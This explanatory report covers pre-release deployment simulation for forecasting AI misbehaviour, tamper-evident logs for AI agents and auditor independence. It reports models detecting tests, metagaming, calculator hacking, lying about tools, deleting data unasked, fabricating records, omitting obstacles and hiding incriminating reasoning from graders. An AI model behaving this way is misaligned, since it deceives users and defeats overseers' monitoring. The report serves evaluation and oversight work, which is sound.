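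## Testing a new model on past real conversations

Evaluators can test a new model on real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, it takes conversations that people had with an older model, deletes that model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. Real messages contain few of the giveaways that models notice in invented ones, so the new model has less reason to suspect a test. However, it is still responding to a recorded conversation with the older model, not to a live user.

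### Five steps and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

OpenAI researchers set out the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Sample. The evaluators pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
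3. Search. An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Forecast. For each known kind, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) counts the bad replies. If it flags 20 in 100,000, the forecast for production is also 20 in 100,000.
5. Check. After the release, the same grader goes through a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the evaluators compare the results with the forecasts.

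The last step is unusual because it can show that a forecast, such as 20 cases per 100,000, was wrong. A score of 92% on an ordinary safety test can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict how often anything will happen in production.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. The conversations came from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 20 categories of misbehaviour included 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

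The studies of the first three models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and scoring rules, meaning they filed them publicly in advance. They replaced the forecasts in April 2026, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. But nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the replacement.

### Better at direction than at exact rates

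The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts cover only harmful content. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour in a comparable category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

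The gap slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. But extremist replies became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only the simulation showed any sign of the increase.

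Forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast will correlate well because some misbehaviours are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for assuming that the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2.

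The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Writing that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
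| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, and the results did not support it. If the grader finds *K* cases in *N* replies, a forecast rate *p* receives the penalty

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is larger the less likely the forecast made that result. The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. Common behaviours tend to count for more in this average, so two bad forecasts, for made-up facts and calculator hacking, outweighed the excellent one for lying about tools. Without made-up facts, the simulation would have come out ahead, but preregistration exists partly to stop researchers from dropping their worst result.

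*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports two mistakes that the researchers found after seeing the real rates. Correcting both made the simulation look worse. The simulation still did better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after they had seen the real rates.

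Harassment shows why the method predicted the direction of a change better than the exact rate. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0, and the simulation of GPT-5.4 was also too low. Because of such errors, the last model's real rate is often a better prediction than the simulation when a rate barely changes. The simulation had the smaller error in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed little, but in 8 of the 11 that changed a lot. However, a developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change.

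One remedy is to simulate both models and apply the relative change to the old model's real rate. For hate, the simulations gave 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.9 by 25.1/14.3 gives about 31, which is closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 39.0 than the original forecast was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also compares one simulation with another, so that errors common to both cancel out. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. If that happens often, the fifth step will lose most of its value.

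### The calculator that looked like a search

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had looked something up. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in these deployments. Their automated audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

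For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear. Instead it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

An error like this likely arises because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. This ruled out old conversations as a cause, so any remaining difference from production had to come from the environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

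The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. Using the most recent conversations may also help, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

### Fewer signs of a test

The researchers had GPT-5.2 redo its own conversations to find out whether the simulation removed the cues that reveal a test. They compared the results with production conversations and traditional tests. The second column of the table comes from separate runs of GPT-5.2 that read each conversation and classified it as real or a test. The other columns show what the model wrote in its own reasoning.

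| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

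The best evidence for the method is that conversations are classified as tests at nearly the same rate in production and simulation. Test awareness should therefore bias the forecasts little. Many of the real conversations classified as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

The comparison was easy, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a new model might detect that they don't sound like its own.

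Production rates are also useful for checking tests that don't replay conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so on deployment prompts. The rates were about the same, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards.

### Agents need a world to act in

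A programming agent such as Codex is much harder to simulate than a chatbot. It opens files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. Eventually the new model will do something that the old one didn't, and the recording won't contain the result. Restoring every file and outside service to its earlier state is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

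OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulator had access to these sources, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without them. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. For two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge picked the simulated continuation about 42% of the time.

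Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it and Sol in simulations of the same 54,218 internal programming tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Some of this difference may come from the models rather than the simulator, because a mix of models had produced the original sessions. OpenAI's system card also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in production and simulation. Astra's awareness rate in real programming sessions would be a better comparison, but OpenAI could only measure that once people were using the model.

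In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that simulated tools can still reveal to a model that it is being tested and influence its behaviour, even when the task came from real use. So deployment simulation makes tests of agents harder to recognise, but not impossible.

The Astra simulation also shows how much the results depend on the grader. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The gap was slightly larger when OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, so remarks about testing don't explain it. But the grader relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The grader may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, making the improvement look larger than it was. This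 matters more for subtle deception than for deleted data, which usually shows in the agent's actions.

### Rare harms and missing conversations

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, but a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one, and the audit would still have to notice it. To have a 95% chance of including one, OpenAI would need to simulate about 30 million.

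Evaluators could deliberately sample risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards. If they sampled one kind of conversation 100 times as often as the rest, they would count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes another compromise, LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end. This can create a rare situation in a realistic setting, but it can't show how often the situation would occur naturally.

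Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model didn't have. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks produced new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. Deployment simulation also usually regenerates only one reply, so it could miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. In early experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

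The main study excluded business accounts, Codex, the API, chats with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. Someone who wants help with a crime has an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat. If misbehaviour is more common in the excluded conversations, the forecast will be too low for ChatGPT as a whole. The check after release won't reveal this, because it excludes the same conversations.

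A weak grader causes a similar problem. Suppose a model misleads users in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader detects only half of these cases. The forecast will be 20, the check after release will also find 20, and the method will appear to have worked. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation resembled production, but not that the grader measured misbehaviour correctly.

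### Who can run the test

OpenAI has the conversations, chooses which ones to exclude, runs the grader and reports the real rates. The public registry makes it hard to alter a forecast quietly, and OpenAI has published results unfavourable to its method. But an outsider who sees only the final figures still has to trust the sample and the grader.

An auditor could test the grader without seeing any private conversations by writing several hundred replies, some with carefully hidden misbehaviour, and mixing them in with the replies the grader receives. The planted replies would work like canary queries. If the grader found only half of the planted cases of misbehaviour, readers would know to treat the published rates as too low. Checking the sample is harder and would probably require access to OpenAI's systems.

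Outsiders can also run their own simulation with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the results with OpenAI's private production data.

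The old chats worked surprisingly well. In the main paper's comparison of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Tests on WildChat also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

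Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader didn't see this reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was much larger for some categories. For example, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for hidden uncertainty, where the grader has to know about doubts that appear in the model's reasoning but not in its answer.

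WildChat is least useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

The researchers also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this and report that a second judge gave nearly the same order, but that judge, o3, was also from OpenAI. A judge from another company would have been a better check. It is also unclear how well WildChat predicts the real behaviour of other companies' models, because only those companies have the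 data to find out.

Any developer can download WildChat, train a model on it and recognise its prompts when an auditor sends them. To prevent this, an auditor could collect new conversations from volunteers, including long sessions with agents, and keep them private until the test. The auditor could safely use each set only once, as with private benchmark questions.

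## Logs: public certificate records and the records of AI agents

An auditor who arrives after an incident has to rely on a log that someone else kept. The keeper of an ordinary log can change an entry, leave one out or show different versions to different readers, and the file may show no sign of it. One of the best-tested remedies is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Much of its design could also work for AI agents, but its weaknesses could carry over too.

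### The break-in at DigiNotar

When someone opens google.com, the browser has to check that it has reached Google and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that domain name. The signer is a certificate authority that the browser trusts. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts users of every site at risk.

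DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the break-in, an intruder entered its network in June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August someone publicly posted a rogue certificate for Google's domains that was still valid. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

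Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't rule out others. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the servers the intruder had taken over, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Without a complete list of the bad certificates, nobody could rely on any that DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately. The break-in helped prompt the creation of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

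### From a fingerprint to a tree

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. One common method produces a 32-byte hash whether the data is a single word or a whole film. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A single hash of a whole log would reveal any change to it, but a reader would have to download all of it to check one certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe a more efficient structure called a hash tree. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log's software hashes each certificate to get H1 to H8. It then hashes these values in pairs, so that H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to H78. It pairs and hashes the four results to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes those two together to get a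 single hash for the whole log, called the root. The log's operator signs and publishes the root.

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The reader, who already has the certificate, does the rest:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get H3, then hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
2. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
3. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

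If the two match, the certificate is in the log. An operator who had left it out would have to find fake hashes that produce the right root, which is infeasible. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries at the end of the log since an earlier version. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. When the log has grown to eight, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The reader hashes H1234 with H56 and checks the result against the old root. Then the reader hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, hashes H1234 with H5678, and checks the result against the new root. If the operator had altered certificate 2 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and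 no set of hashes would produce both roots. With a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

### One log in two versions

An operator can pass both checks and still cheat by keeping two logs. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper about private database searches, describes a case where log A contains a rogue certificate and log B does not. The operator shows A to browsers, which accept the certificate because it is in the log, and shows B to anyone looking for rogue certificates. Both logs pass the checks because each only ever grows and has valid proofs.

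Readers can defend against this by comparing what they saw. Independent organisations called monitors keep full copies of the logs and search them for suspicious certificates. If a browser and a monitor compare their signed roots for the same number of entries, they will find that the roots of A and B differ. The operator signed both, so the two signatures are evidence of cheating that anyone can check.

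In practice, browsers make few such comparisons. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that browsers were originally meant to exchange roots with each other, but apparently none ever did. Browsers don't usually ask for proof that a certificate is in the log either, because the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Instead they accept the operator's signed promise to add the certificate soon, within 24 hours under Chrome's rules. An operator could break that promise, but Chrome requires promises from at least two logs, so a secret certificate would take a dishonest authority and two dishonest operators. That would be much harder to arrange than the 2011 break-in at a single company, but users still have to trust the logs, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge.

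Chrome also checks a small proportion of connections to see whether Google knows about the certificate that a log promised to include. Google introduced this audit to counter broken promises, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026). It works much better against mass surveillance than against a targeted attack. If it covered one connection in 10,000 (an invented figure) and each victim made one connection, an attack on 300,000 people would trigger about 30 checks and almost certainly be discovered. An attack on 100 people would have only a 1% chance of triggering a check.

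### A certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version an authority submits to a log before issuing the final certificate. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google's staff found it in the public logs. It came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to believe that users had been at risk.

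Symantec then investigated itself and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) writes in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. After a second audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The public logs didn't contain every certificate, because Chrome required logging for only one class at the time, but they were enough to show that Symantec's first account was incomplete. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

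A public log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs for looking up websites. Fina said they were tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them publicly, including Zhang (2025) in *Incident Report*.

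Cloudflare sells this kind of monitoring, but its own system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The system also produced so many other alerts that the company hadn't switched it on for all its domains. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* compared the results of six monitors and found 14 potential flaws in their design or implementation.

### Unchanged, but not necessarily true or complete

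The google.com entry was genuine in every way the log could check, since an authority had signed it and nobody had altered it afterward. But only Google knew that it hadn't asked for the certificate. A tamper-evident log, like a signed image from a nuclear inspector's camera, shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was made, not whether it was true to begin with.

The hash tree doesn't make a log complete either, because an authority can choose not to submit a certificate. Many browsers discourage this by rejecting certificates that lack a log operator's promise to record them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use against their users. Most programs that use Cloudflare's look-up service don't require this promise. If Fina had not logged its test certificates voluntarily, the 12 might never have been discovered.

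### What agents report about their own work

An AI agent can leave several accounts of what it did. One is its own report to the user, in which it might say that it has updated the files and all the tests passed. Another is the record kept by the harness, the program that runs the agent by passing messages between the language model and its tools. The tools and machines may also keep records, such as a mail server's list of delivered messages.

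The agent's own report is the weakest of these. In December 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A plausible file is therefore poor evidence that the original survived. The audits don't show how often models do this in ordinary use, because the auditors were AI agents that kept adjusting tasks to bring out bad behaviour.

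A report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The evaluators could count the omissions because they had created the obstacles. A user who receives a confident summary doesn't know that a file was missing, but a record of the agent's failed attempt to open it would show this.

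### A seal on a false record

The harness's record seems more reliable than the agent's summary, and a developer can protect it with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. But whoever controls the whole chain can change an old entry and recalculate every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if someone has kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. If a company sent that hash, without any of the entries, to an outside auditor every hour, it could no longer secretly rewrite anything more than an hour old.

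A harness can still write a false record in the first place. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 records as intact, because they had not been changed after they were written.

The researchers had also kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

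It also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one action at a time. When a model asked for several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, this or a similar rejection left a gap in the record, and nothing in the saved file showed that anything was missing.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, tried to make the changes hard to spot, and asked readers which records had been altered. The table shows how often each reader flagged a record as altered. The last row comes from a different set of records, for which the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began.

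| Reader or method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with an outside record | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 wrongly |

Even Claude Sonnet 5, the reader that was best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, would be of little use where tampering is rare. If one record in 100 were altered, it would flag about half of the altered records, but also 5% of the unaltered ones. Only about 9% of the records it flagged would have been altered.

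The outside record has to cover the machine as well as the conversation with the model. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. An agent in that position could give a false report in good faith. The logged messages contained the same false result, so they couldn't reveal the change. But the test program had also returned a failure code to the operating system, and the outside record of that code exposed the change in all 11 runs where it mattered.

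The study covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes, with five harnesses, so longer or more varied work may be harder to check. The comparison also assumes that whoever runs the outside record is honest. Dai and colleagues tested one safeguard against dishonesty by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, all of which matched. But when an AI company runs its own model on its own computers, it is both provider and operator, so an auditor would need some other source to check against.

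Few agents seem to have even the first kind of outside record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for building or running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. The finding covers only what the software provides, and companies that use these programs may add such records themselves.

### Checking a claim about emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, the company first has to state which emails and dates it covers, what counts as approval, which records would show whether the claim is true, and who writes them. Here, approval means that a signed-in person gave permission beforehand for a particular recipient and attachment. A separate server records these permissions, and every outgoing email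 passes through a mail gateway that keeps its own log.

One email has a matching permission and a matching delivery, so it followed the rule. For another, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in the chat window. The gateway delivered that email, but the permission server's complete log has no permission for it, which is enough to disprove the company's claim.

In a third case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have hidden one, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor can't tell which until another record identifies the sender. Zhao also says that a lost permission log doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, although losing it is itself a failure.

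One well-documented unapproved email can disprove the claim that every email was approved, but thousands of approved emails don't establish it unless the records would also have revealed any unapproved one. Zhao proves this for a simple model in which the agent's operators can leave actions out of their own log but can't alter the gateway's log. Adding more signatures to the operators' log doesn't reveal the omissions, because the signatures are still valid when an action was never logged.

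The remedy resembles the browser's refusal to accept unlogged certificates. The mail gateway could check that each email has permission before delivering it, and write its own log entry for each delivery. An unapproved email would then not be delivered, unless the agent had another way to send it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover risks and modifications, monitoring after the system goes on the market, and monitoring of its operation. Companies must keep them for at least six months, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026).

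As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

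Whether an agent is covered depends on what people use it for, so one that screens job applicants probably would be, but one that tidies a programmer's folders probably wouldn't. Zhao mainly criticizes Article 12 for requiring logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore comply with a log written entirely by the agent's own harness. The legal minimum of six months may also be too short. When Cloudflare learned of Fina's certificates, the first was more than 18 months old, so a log kept for only six months would no longer have contained it.

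Keeping agents' logs for longer creates a privacy problem, because they can contain people's emails and files. *aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. Its hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive content rather than the content itself, so an operator can erase the content after a set period and still prove that nobody has altered the list of actions and decisions.

### What a log can establish about an agent

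An auditor can establish quite a lot about what an agent did if they have an honest outside record and a hash that someone else holds. The table gives some examples.

| Claim | Record that could establish it | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has changed this entry since Tuesday | A hash chain or tree, and a hash that an outsider has held since Tuesday | Whether the entry was true |
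| The agent sent this email | The mail gateway's log, if it identifies the program that sent it | Why the agent sent it |
| The agent sent no other external emails | The complete log of a gateway that all email has to pass | Messages sent by other routes |
| A person approved this email | A permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and attachment | Whether the person read and understood it |
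| The tests passed | The test program's result, recorded outside the harness | Whether the tests were any good |

Confirming which model was running is a separate problem that may require secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. Judgements such as "the agent disclosed nothing confidential" are even harder to verify, because someone has to read the messages and decide what counts as confidential.

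Logs are weakest as evidence of motives. A log can show that a model wrote down a reason before it deleted a file, and that nobody has edited the reason since, but it can't show that this was the real reason.

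## Who chooses and pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat and AI laboratories

Comparing an agent's log with an outside record works only if whoever keeps the outside record is honest. Auditors have a reason to be dishonest if the company they are checking chose them, pays them and can replace them. A large experiment with factories in western India measured how much this arrangement affects audits and how much of the harm a regulator can undo.

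### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in Gujarat have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory hires the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust. The report goes to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

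The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing a false report, and could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that filed no audit report.

Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the results unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At those prices, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

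### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before. The other 233, chosen at random, got a different system:

1. Assignment. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Fixed pay. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
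3. Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, for the same pollutants at the same spot, typically 10 days later. Auditors knew the 20% figure, but nobody announced the visits.
4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

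If each audit visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented the results of 10 visits would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. A single mismatch wouldn't prove much, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The accuracy score therefore averaged many comparisons. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results.

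Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the 240 factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this could happen. The researchers needed those visits to tell how honest the ordinary audits were. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at 408 of the 473 factories.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. Many of these were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have looked more suspicious.

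Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to give a false pass, a fall of 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform closed 50% to 70% of that gap. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't just bring in more honest ones.

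The factories' behavior changed too. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

"False" here means that a reading disagreed with the back-check, and an honest auditor could also have produced such a reading. Factories knew their audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters properly for the day. The auditor would then have measured clean exhaust, and the college dirty exhaust 10 days later. But factories under the new system also knew their dates, so this can't explain why false passes fell by 80%. The reform did nothing about the roughly 30% of factories in each group that never filed a report.

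### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the new system got all four parts, so comparing the two groups gives only their combined effect. To test each part separately, the researchers would have needed to assign factories to different combinations of the parts. There are 16 possible combinations, which would have left about 30 factories for each. Even after dropping the few combinations that make no sense, such as pay for accuracy without back-checks, the groups would have been too small to detect moderate effects.

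Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks alone would have been a weak incentive if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would have kept getting work. Random assignment alone would have failed if the fee didn't cover the measurements. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money without measuring. The higher fee made honest work affordable but, on average, not more profitable than cheating, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all and the average fee rose by only 21,000.

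Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy improved their reporting further in the second year. This evidence is weaker than that for the main result, because the researchers didn't randomly choose which auditors received this pay, and auditors may have learned other things by then.

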